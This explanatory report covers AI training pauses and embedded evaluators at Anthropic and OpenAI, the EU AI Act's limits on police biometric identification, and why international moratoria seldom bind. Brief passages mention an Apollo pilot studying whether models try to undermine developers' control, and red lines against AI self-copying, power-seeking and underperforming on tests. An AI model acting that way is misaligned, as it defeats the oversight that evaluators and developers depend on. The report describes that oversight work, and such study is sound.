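Critics question whether Anthropic gave up anything by delaying. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks training them further, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins.

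The best evidence that something changed is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. According to the Tech Trenches essay, the prospectus already told investors that the company had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. A company that lies in a prospectus risks lawsuits, so even this critical essay accepts that Anthropic moved the date. It also notes that the shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain the rise, but investors clearly weren't alarmed.

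Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter version of the 60-to-90-day wait that its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company calls its wait experimental. During the 14 days, staff may use a new model for alignment, security and safety work, but not to make future models more capable.

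A 14-day wait before using a new model slows research only as much as the model would have sped it up. Suppose researchers work 30 per cent faster with the new model. In 14 days they would have done what takes 18.2 days with the old one. With the wait they do 14 days' worth, and need a little over three days at the new speed to make up the difference. If a new model arrived every four months, Anthropic would lose about ten days a year. The loss would be much larger if new models could do research that older ones could not do at all.

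The wait also requires Anthropic to decide what counts as safety research. For instance, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning might help researchers detect deception and make the next model more capable. Employees who want to use the new model early have a reason to call such a project safety work, and only someone inside the company could tell how often they do.

### What outside evaluators can see

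Embedded evaluators could check this. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having them, and he called them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further than OpenAI's with its evaluators. Since October, six METR employees have had office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

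The main dispute in the negotiations was over publication, because the facts that outsiders need to judge a risk can also be trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI both initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, without revealing the removed information.

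METR was the only evaluator with this much access in October. Anthropic has two lower tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report on these terms.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to removals they can challenge in public.

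OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest pilot whose terms are public. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control of them or of their successors. They will look at training, testing and internal use, and check whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will study the large training run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

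Several researchers said this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule might well deter someone from reporting that a pause had ended too early.

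OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It also said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and the work they will do, but suspects the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, so readers can at least discount its findings accordingly.

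The terms that the companies and evaluators have described cover access and publication, but not the power to stop a training run or block a release. The companies also choose their evaluators, so they might not invite back one that criticizes them.

Anthropic's restart in January could be the first real test of the arrangement. If the company declared itself satisfied on 10 January, but METR's staff could see that engineers had not finished isolating the computers that will hold the new model, METR could publish its disagreement within days. Anthropic might require it to remove details of the security flaw, and METR could publicly object to that too. Customers, investors and members of Congress would then know that an informed outsider disputed the decision. Nobody could have told them that about OpenAI's restart in August. Pretraining would continue unless the criticism persuaded Anthropic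 to stop it.

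## How calls for a European biometric ban became a qualified prohibition

A law is harder to change than a company's promise, but those who vote on it can alter its terms before it passes. Between January 2020 and June 2023, European institutions proposed a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places, then a general ban, then a moratorium with conditions. The law they eventually adopted, the EU's AI Act, instead prohibits police from using live biometric identification in public places, except in the cases it lists.

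### From a temporary ban to a list of exceptions

In January 2020, journalists obtained a draft White Paper on AI from the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. One policy option was to prohibit facial recognition in public places "for a definite period (e.g. 3–5 years)", according to Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*. During that time, experts would develop a method for assessing the technology's effects. Silicon UK's *EU Proposes Five-Year Ban On Facial Recognition Technology* reported possible exceptions for research and security projects, and MIT Technology Review noted that the draft did not say which projects these might be.

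This ban would have had a sunset date and a programme of work, but no condition for lifting it. If the experts still had no method after five years, police and shops could presumably have switched the cameras on. *European Union Contemplates Banning Facial Recognition For Three To Five Years* (Samsel, 2020) reports that the Commission's own draft described the ban as a "far-reaching measure" that might hold back the technology. In the final White Paper, published in February 2020, the Commission dropped the idea and promised a public debate on whether anything could justify such use.

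On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal prohibited the police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They could use it to search for victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for people suspected of any of 32 kinds of crime. A judge or an independent authority would normally have to approve each use beforehand. The later argument was about whether to remove these exceptions.

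*Joint Opinion 5/2021*, published in June 2021, called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people's features in public places. It was issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Computer Weekly reports that the proposed ban covered faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voices and keystrokes "in any context", so it would have applied to supermarkets as well as the police.

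They criticised the Commission's reasoning on two points. First, they argued that the exception for suspects could become the norm, because there are nearly always enough serious criminals at large to justify leaving the cameras on. Second, they doubted that live identification was always more intrusive than later identification. Even if the police take a week to identify everyone at a political protest, people may be just as afraid to attend the next one.

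The European Parliament took a third position in October 2021. In the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), a non-binding resolution, its members asked for a permanent ban on automated recognition in public places, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021) reports. They also asked for a moratorium on police facial recognition used to identify people, except to identify victims of crime. The moratorium would last until four conditions held:

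- Technical standards fully respect fundamental rights.
- The results are free of bias and discrimination.
- The law provides strict safeguards against misuse, along with democratic control and oversight.
- Empirical evidence shows that using the technology is necessary and proportionate.

The last condition is the most demanding. Bachelet's conditions for lifting a moratorium, published a few weeks earlier, required evidence about errors and bias but not about benefits. To satisfy Parliament, a police force would have needed something like a comparison of similar places with and without cameras, which the Croydon pilot lacked. Like Bachelet, the members of Parliament did not say who would decide whether the conditions had been met. They passed the resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions (Pingen, 2021, *EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing*).

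In June 2023 Parliament settled its position for negotiating the AI Act with the governments, and dropped its earlier call for a moratorium. It now wanted to prohibit live biometric identification in public places without exception. Police would have been allowed to search recorded footage only for a serious crime that had already happened, and only with a judge's permission. A flat prohibition was simpler to write into law than a moratorium, and may also have seemed a better starting point for bargaining.

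### What each side gained

Member state governments, which run or fund police forces, also had to approve the AI Act in the Council. Four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block such a law. France, Italy and Spain together have nearly 40 per cent, so they would have needed only one more country. France was already planning in early 2020 to permit video surveillance with facial recognition. In December 2022 the governments agreed on a common position that would have widened the exceptions, for instance to cover threats to critical infrastructure.

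Governments also had less to lose on this point than the members of Parliament who wanted a ban. If the talks had failed, there would have been no EU-wide prohibition on live identification, and police could have carried on under national law and existing data protection rules. Governments did want the rest of the Act, which gave them a reason to reach a deal. But European elections were due in June 2024, and a long delay would have left the matter to a new Parliament, in which supporters of a ban might have had fewer seats.

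The two sides reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks. Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU* notes that the deal departed from the full ban Parliament had asked for.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live search for suspects | 32 kinds of crime, maximum sentence of at least three years | Prohibited | 16 kinds of crime, maximum sentence of at least four years |
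| Live search for victims and missing people | Victims of crime, including missing children | Prohibited | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people |
| Deadline for seeking permission in an emergency | None | Not applicable | 24 hours |
| Search of stored footage | No special permission | A judge's permission, for serious crimes only | Permission up to 48 hours after the search, for any crime, and none to identify a suspect for the first time |

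Governments got the exceptions back and also secured much lighter rules for stored footage and an exclusion that leaves national security uses to national law. Karolina Iwanska of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) worries that governments will use that exclusion to avoid scrutiny, for example when they watch environmental activists, according to Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026).

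Parliament halved the list of crimes, and the police must meet a deadline in emergencies, assess the effects on people's rights and register their systems. Its negotiators also got the Act to prohibit companies from building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, as Clearview did, and to prohibit employers and schools from using software to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The data protection bodies lost more, because the Act does not prohibit a supermarket from identifying its customers by their faces. It classes such systems as high-risk, so from December 2027 the supermarket will have duties such as keeping logs and having people oversee the system, in addition to its duties under general data protection law.

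### The rules for live identification

The prohibition in Article 5(1)(h) of the Act applies only when the police use remote biometric identification live, in a place open to the public, and for law enforcement. A privately owned shopping centre counts as open to the public. The prohibition does not cover a shopkeeper looking for shoplifters or a detective searching last week's recordings.

The police may use live identification when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

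1. To search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
2. To prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
3. To find or identify someone suspected of a crime listed in Annex II of the Act, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces this wording. The list includes murder, rape, terrorism and armed robbery.

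None of these exceptions gives a police force permission by itself. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, each member state can choose whether to use them. The police then have to go through several steps:

1. **National law.** The state passes a law that permits some or all of these uses and sets out the procedure. It may be stricter than the Act.
2. **Impact assessment.** The police assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights.
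3. **Registration.** They enter the system in an EU database, in a section closed to the public.
4. **Authorisation.** A judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding, approves each use in advance. There must be objective evidence that it is necessary and proportionate, and it must be limited in time, place and the people sought.
5. **Notification.** The police report each use to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act.

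In an emergency, the police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results, according to Mishcon de Reya's account of the Act's recitals. They can never arrest someone, or take any other decision that harms them legally, based on a match alone.

### One request at a station

Suppose the police are looking for a woman wanted for armed robbery, which carries up to ten years in prison. An informant says she will leave the city by train on Friday evening. The country has passed the necessary law, and the police have finished the impact assessment and registered the system.

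The police ask a judge for permission to run the station's cameras from 5 to 11 p.m., with only the wanted woman's face on the watchlist. The judge asks why officers with photographs would not be enough. The police answer that the station has eleven entrances and about 30,000 people will pass through in those six hours. The judge grants permission. At 6.40 p.m. the software raises an alert, and an officer compares the camera image with her watchlist photograph, checks her identity card and arrests her under the existing warrant. The police switch the cameras off and notify the two authorities.

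If the police had asked to add 400 people wanted for ordinary burglary, the judge would have had to refuse, because burglary is not in Annex II. The Act also allows live use only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual", which *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* quotes. This rules out the Metropolitan Police's practice of checking passers-by against a long list of wanted people.

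Still, the cameras in the example would scan the faces of 30,000 people who had nothing to do with the robbery. The Act also sets no maximum length for an authorisation and no limit on consecutive authorisations. If the police asked every Friday to look for a different suspect, each request could be proportionate on its own, but regular passengers would have their faces scanned every week. The data protection bodies worried about this when they considered the exception for suspects.

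Now suppose the police had only a recording of the robber's face and no name. Searching for that face in a database of photographs is retrospective identification, which falls under Article 26(10). The provision, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, requires no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. Such identification may be the most common use of facial recognition in policing. Once the police knew who she was, they would need authorisation to look for her in recordings from other stations, but they could request it up to 48 hours after starting.

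| | Live identification | Retrospective identification |
|---|---|---|
| Which crimes | The 16 kinds in Annex II, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Who authorises it | A judge or an independent administrative authority | A judge or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review |
| Latest time to ask | In advance, or within 24 hours in an emergency | Within 48 hours in any case |
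| When nobody has to authorise it | Never | The initial identification of a suspect |
| National law permitting it | Required by the Act | Not required by the Act |
| In application from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

Article 26(10) still bars police from searching footage in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. They must record each use in the case file, submit annual reports, and delete the data if the authority refuses permission. As with live identification, a match alone can't justify a decision against someone.

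The difference between the two sets of rules gives police a reason to wait. If they searched the station's recordings on Saturday morning instead of scanning live on Friday evening, they could look for a burglar as well as an armed robber. They would probably miss the chance to stop the robber before she boarded, which is why live identification is more useful to them. But if they wanted to find out who attended a demonstration, they would lose almost nothing by waiting.

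### Conditions for restarting become terms of use

Most of the safeguards in the Act resemble the conditions in Parliament's 2021 resolution, but the moratorium the resolution called for would have stopped police facial recognition until the safeguards existed and the evidence was available. The Act lets police use the technology as long as they observe the safeguards each time, and nobody has to show before the first use that it works well enough in general.

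Parliament's condition about necessity changed the most. It would have required evidence about police facial recognition as a whole, whereas a judge authorising a search under the Act considers one suspect and one station. The judge may be well placed to decide whether officers with photographs would be enough, but not whether the benefits of a thousand such searches a year justify their effect on everyone else.

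The qualified prohibition still lets the police use live identification to search for a kidnapped child, which a moratorium on all live identification would prevent. It works only if judges refuse improper requests and the police obey their decisions.

Countries that have not passed an enabling law still have something like a moratorium, because their police may not use live identification until one passes. Virginia's 2021 restriction worked similarly. But a national parliament can pass the law whenever it has the votes, without producing evidence about accuracy or benefit. Italy has done so, with the decree on police use that took effect in September 2026.

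### Hungary and the banned march

The prohibition took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Act defines live use as identification without significant delay. The guidelines generally treat a delay as significant once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them.

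Hungary's parliament soon tested the prohibition's limits. On 18 March 2025 it passed a law that let the police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned assembly became a petty offence, punishable by a fine. The police already had a central system for comparing faces, introduced in 2016 for use against terrorists and international criminals. According to Qubit, the system draws on the photographs in identity cards, driving licences and passports, so it covers most Hungarians. Its extension to demonstrators resembles the erosion of limits that Hartzog and Selinger predict.

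ECNL, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and two other organisations examined the system and concluded that the police could in effect use it in real time. If so, using it on marchers would violate the AI Act, because a petty offence fits none of the three exceptions. If the police instead worked from recordings after the march, Article 5 would not apply. Article 26(10), which requires a link to a criminal offence or one of a few other grounds, would probably still prohibit this use, but it did not yet apply.

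More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest in June 2025 despite the ban, according to Washington Blade's *Hungarian authorities lift Budapest Pride ban* (2026). The police brought no proceedings against the participants, so no court had to decide whether identifying them would have been legal. Máté Szabó of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ) thinks the cameras still had an effect by warning people that the police might identify them later. Nobody knows how many people stayed home, though the size of the crowd shows that many ignored the warning.

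At the time of the march, the Act's prohibition had been in force for almost five months, but its chapter on penalties applied only from 2 August 2025, according to *Article 113*, a reproduction of the timetable. Even now, each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined. A government that wants its police to break the rules is unlikely to have given anyone the power to fine them heavily. The Commission can bring a case against a state at the EU's Court of Justice, but that can take years. No authority appears to have announced a penalty against a police force for illegal live identification.

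Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán's government in April 2026, and that month the Court of Justice ruled against the 2021 law on which the Pride ban was based. The police allowed the 2026 march. But Infobae's *Un año después de la prohibición de Orbán* (2026) reported in May that the facial recognition power was still in force, and in June campaigners asked the new government to repeal the provisions against marchers (HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026)). In September Szabó said that the government had still not changed the facial recognition law, and that parliament had passed it in a week and could repeal it just as quickly.

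In October the Hungarian parliament voted to remove anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from Orbán's legislation, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026). Világgazdaság's summary of the package, in *„Köszönik a pedofilok* (2026), covers sexual content unsuitable for children, criminal records and children left in hospitals, but does not mention facial recognition. The police may therefore still have the power to use facial recognition, although they have less occasion to do so. Szabó warns against judging such a power by how much people trust the current government, because the next one will inherit it.

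### The delay to December 2027

Article 26(10) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few weeks before that date the EU postponed it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date for the duties of those who use these systems, including the police.

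The Omnibus therefore delays the safeguards for retrospective identification while police continue to use it. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require police to get permission to search stored footage, to record each search in the case file or to publish anything about these searches. In the meantime, an EU directive on police data still allows them to process biometric data only when strictly necessary, and some countries have stricter laws. The Omnibus does not change the prohibition on live identification or the steps that Article 5 attaches to the exceptions.

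The EU gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that help companies comply were late, and so were the national bodies that check compliance. Both are good reasons to give software makers more time, but they are much less convincing for Article 26(10), because police do not need a technical standard to ask a judge for permission. The legislators could have postponed the makers' duties and let the authorisation rule apply on time.

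The Act lets retrospective searches continue during the delay, while the people who would benefit from the safeguards wait. A moratorium would have suspended the searches until the safeguards applied, so the late standards would have prolonged the suspension by sixteen months and given police forces reason to complain about the slow progress.

The 2024 Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, unless the maker significantly changed the design before then. The Omnibus keeps a grace period for systems already on the market and clarifies which ones qualify. A police force that bought its software in 2025 and never replaced it might therefore argue that it need not seek authorisation under Article 26(10) until 2030.

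## Why international calls for moratoria rarely bind

The EU could restrict police cameras in 27 countries because its members have given it the power to make law, but the UN officials who called for moratoria on AI have no such power. Bachelet's call in 2021 changed no country's legal obligations, and within weeks governments had agreed on a weaker text. Yet states have obeyed other moratoria that had no more legal force than hers, so legal force alone doesn't explain why some calls work and others don't.

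### What each kind of text obliges states to do

A call for a moratorium can appear in several kinds of international text:

- A special rapporteur's report gives the views of an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. Kaye's 2019 report on spyware was one of these.
- A High Commissioner's report gives the views of the UN's most senior human rights official. The Council had asked for Bachelet's 2021 report, but that did not commit it to her recommendations.
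- A Human Rights Council resolution contains the recommendations of a body of 47 elected states.
- A General Assembly resolution contains the recommendations of a body to which all 193 member states belong. The Assembly can bind members on internal matters such as the UN budget, but not on how their police use cameras.
- A treaty binds the states that ratify it, once enough of them have done so.

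The UN Security Council can order states to act, but the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto its decisions. General Assembly resolutions can help a rule become customary law, which binds states without a treaty. A rule becomes customary law only if states generally follow it and believe the law requires them to.

### What governments did with the 2021 call

The UN Human Rights Council adopted its next privacy resolution, *Right to privacy in the digital age*, on 7 October 2021, about three weeks after Bachelet published her report. The Council welcomed her office's work on privacy and noted its reports "with interest", but did not ask for a moratorium. It asked states to ensure that facial recognition does not enable arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, and to refrain from using surveillance technology in ways that violate human rights.

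A police force that believes its cameras are lawful would have to switch them off under Bachelet's recommendation until the authorities had demonstrated that they met her conditions. Under the Council's resolution, it could leave them on, and someone else would have to show that the surveillance was unlawful. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, welcomed the resolution but urged the Council to support the global moratorium that UN experts had called for.

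*Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023) used stronger language than the UN Human Rights Council had two years earlier. The Council acknowledged that some applications of new technologies "may not be compatible with international human rights law" and said that remote biometric surveillance raised serious concerns about proportionality. It came closest to setting a condition for lifting a moratorium in a paragraph on digital and biometric identity programmes, such as national identity cards that store fingerprints. In 2021 it had asked states to operate these programmes "with" safeguards in place, and in 2023 it changed this to "after" safeguards were in place. A government that followed the new wording would have to wait for the safeguards, but the paragraph does not cover cameras that search a crowd.

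The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in general, 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, on 21 March 2024. The United States proposed it, and China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored it, according to Radio Moldova's *UN adopts first global artificial intelligence resolution*. Most of the resolution encourages countries to develop AI and share its benefits, but in paragraph 5 the Assembly called on states to give up, or never start using, any AI system that is "impossible to operate" without breaking human rights law, and any that creates "undue risks" for people's rights.

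ARTICLE 19 and other campaign groups strongly commended this wording. It goes further than the Council's because it calls on states to stop using some systems altogether. However, "impossible" is a very high standard. If the police could lawfully use live facial recognition to find one kidnapped child, the system would not be impossible to operate lawfully. "Undue risks" could cover more systems, but the Assembly did not define the phrase or appoint anyone to apply it. It also limited the resolution to non-military AI.

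The Council of Europe, whose human rights court decided *Glukhin*, has gone furthest towards a legal obligation. Article 16(4) of its 2024 convention on AI requires each party only to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or another measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that regards its police cameras as lawful doesn't have to assess them, and one that has doubts can consider a moratorium and choose a milder measure.

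The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. By late October 2026, only the European Union, which is not a member, had ratified it. The other 20 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, had not, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Even if the four remaining ratifications, including at least three from members, came on 10 December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027. It would probably change little inside the EU, which has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act.

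### Six possible causes

People offer several explanations for why such calls so seldom stop anything:

1. The body that makes the call cannot legislate, so a government can ignore it without breaking the law.
2. The states it addresses buy and use the technology themselves. A government that has just paid for cameras is unlikely to vote to switch them off.
3. Diplomats often draft by consensus, which lets a few reluctant governments remove any strong wording.
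4. Nobody has the authority to judge whether the lifting condition has been met. Governments may be afraid to start a suspension that they can't be sure of ending.
5. States can't easily check whether others are complying.
6. A state that continues gains an advantage over those that stop.

All six weaknesses apply to at least some of the calls to suspend AI, so the AI record alone can't show which matter most. Older moratoria are a better test because some worked despite having several of the same weaknesses.

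### Driftnets and radioactive waste

Driftnets are walls of nylon mesh that hang in the open sea, and in the 1980s some were about 50 kilometres long. Fleets from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan used them to catch squid and tuna, but the nets also killed dolphins, seabirds and salmon from North American rivers. In December 1989 the UN General Assembly recommended a moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas from mid-1992. The countries concerned could lift it in a region if they adopted effective conservation measures based on sound statistical analysis. By 1991 scientists had reviewed the evidence but had not shown that the nets were harmless, and the Assembly asked for a complete moratorium by the end of 1992.

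The UN General Assembly's two resolutions against large driftnets on the high seas were non-binding and adopted by consensus. But in 1992 the United States passed a law to close its ports to boats that kept using the nets and ban fish imports from their home countries. The Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese fleets largely stopped on time, although some Italian boats continued in the Mediterranean for years. Taiwan was not a UN member, so the threat to its exports probably mattered more than the resolutions.

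Countries took a decade to stop dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea. The parties to the London Convention, a 1972 treaty on dumping, adopted a voluntary moratorium in 1983 and asked experts to assess the risks. When the experts reached no conclusion in 1985, the parties extended the moratorium indefinitely. According to Herzog and Parson, countries observed it unevenly. The United Kingdom planned to continue dumping, but its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. The Soviet Union denied dumping, but a 1993 report disclosed that it had routinely dumped waste.

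In October 1993 Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons of waste in the Sea of Japan. Its environment minister pointed out that the moratorium was voluntary and that Russia had not joined it. The next month, the parties voted to turn the moratorium into a binding ban, with five abstentions and no votes against. Russia dropped its objection to the ban in 2005, after Japan had promised to help pay for a plant to process the waste on land.

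By 1993, the expert panel had found no evidence of significant harm. If the moratorium had really depended on the risk assessment, dumping might have resumed, but public pressure had changed most governments' minds about it.

### Whaling and nuclear tests

Under a 1946 treaty, members of the International Whaling Commission can set catch limits by a three-quarters majority, and a limit legally binds every member that does not object within 90 days. In 1982 they voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial limits to zero from 1986 and to reconsider by 1990. The Scientific Committee then reported that whalers could sustainably catch some stocks. Members opposed to whaling wanted a system to enforce the limits first, and the committee's chairman resigned. Those members have since blocked every attempt to end the moratorium.

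The legal obligation did not stop the most determined whalers. Norway had objected in time and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure but kept killing whales under an exception for research. It left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Still, the catch has been far smaller than before the moratorium.

Governments largely stopped testing nuclear weapons even without a binding agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom suspended their tests in 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. That moratorium collapsed in 1961, after France tested its first bomb and the talks stalled. The governments tried again in the early 1990s, beginning with a Soviet moratorium in 1991. France broke its moratorium in 1995 but restored it after worldwide protests.

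The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 will take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. Even so, from 1999 to 2024 North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion. Other countries can detect a large explosion because it shakes the ground. Established nuclear powers also need tests less than they once did, because they can check their warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments.

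Moratoria on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for warheads have been less successful and are harder to verify. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all declared one. Cleobury notes that these commitments failed to persuade China and Pakistan to negotiate a treaty.

### Executions

Since 2007 the UN General Assembly has repeatedly called on states to suspend executions, as a step towards abolishing the death penalty. The first resolution passed by 104 votes to 54, with 29 abstentions, and the 2024 resolution by 130 to 32, with 22 abstentions. Abolitionists can point to a growing majority, but Iran, Saudi Arabia and other countries that regularly execute people have continued to do so.

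Governments that want to keep the death penalty face few consequences for ignoring the UN General Assembly's calls for a moratorium on executions. Consensus drafting can't explain their refusals, because the Assembly put these resolutions to a vote and kept the word "moratorium" in them. Competition can't explain them either, because executing prisoners gives a state no advantage over others.

### Which causes survive

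| Possible cause | Driftnets | Radioactive dumping | Whaling | Nuclear testing since 1991 | Death penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal power to impose the suspension | Yes | Yes, until the ban | No | Yes | Yes |
| States addressed did it themselves | Some | Some | Some | Yes | Some |
| Text needed a consensus | Yes | No | No | No; states made their own pledges | No |
| Nobody named to judge the condition | Yes | No; the parties decided | No; the commission decided | Each state judged for itself | Yes |
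| Breaches hard to detect | Partly | Yes | Partly | No, except for small tests | Partly |
| Continuing brought an advantage | Yes | Yes, cheaper disposal | Yes | Less than before | No |
| Result | Largely obeyed | Uneven, then a binding ban | Much less whaling, with exceptions | Largely obeyed | Opponents continue |

Legal force matters less than it seems. States largely obeyed the driftnet resolutions and their own testing moratoria without a treaty in force, while some whalers avoided a binding decision. Consensus drafting is not a general explanation either, because the driftnet resolutions were drafted by consensus and set a clear deadline. It may explain why the Human Rights Council left out the moratorium Bachelet had called for.

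Specifying who decides whether the condition for lifting a moratorium has been met seems to affect how the moratorium ends more than whether states obey it. The International Whaling Commission had a clear procedure and a scientific committee, but its members still could not agree to resume commercial whaling. That experience might deter governments from joining another moratorium, but there is little direct evidence that it has.

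The second, fifth and sixth causes survive in a combined form. A government that uses a technology will keep using it if it gains more than it expects to lose. Suppose continuing is worth g, the chance that others detect and punish it is p, and the punishment costs c. On purely material grounds, the government should stop when

p × c > g.

Suppose a country earns $100 million a year from driftnets and sells $500 million of fish to the United States. If it sees a 30 per cent chance of losing those sales, it expects to lose $150 million by continuing to use driftnets, so it should stop. At a 10 per cent chance, it expects to lose only $50 million and will probably continue. The punishment can also be damage to a country's reputation, as it was for France in 1995, or workers refusing to load the ships, as it was for the British dumping programme.

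Somebody else must have a reason to penalize a state that ignores a moratorium, and in most of the successful cases the activity harmed people abroad. Driftnets killed other countries' salmon, radioactive waste threatened their coasts, and atmospheric nuclear tests spread fallout around the world. The death penalty and police facial recognition mostly affect people under the laws of the state that uses them, but a foreign government may act even when the people harmed are not its own. In October 2019 the United States restricted American exports to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies, and to police bodies in Xinjiang, over high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Governments have a more direct reason to act against spyware, because other states use it against people abroad. In November 2021 the United States put similar restrictions on NSO Group, the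 maker of Pegasus.

Herzog and Parson studied five cases, too few to prove a general rule, and chose them from moratoria that had taken effect. Historians rarely study calls that everyone ignored, so these cases probably make success look more common than it is.

### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel Prize winners, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and have them in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The signatories did not list the red lines, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Many of them had signed an earlier statement with specific red lines, which would have prohibited AI from copying itself without permission, seeking power, carrying out cyberattacks on its own, or doing badly on tests to hide its abilities.

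At the start of December 2026, with a month left, governments had agreed on no such limits. The nearest result was a declaration that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, initiated and 22 leaders endorsed in September. The leaders wanted companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. The declaration is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

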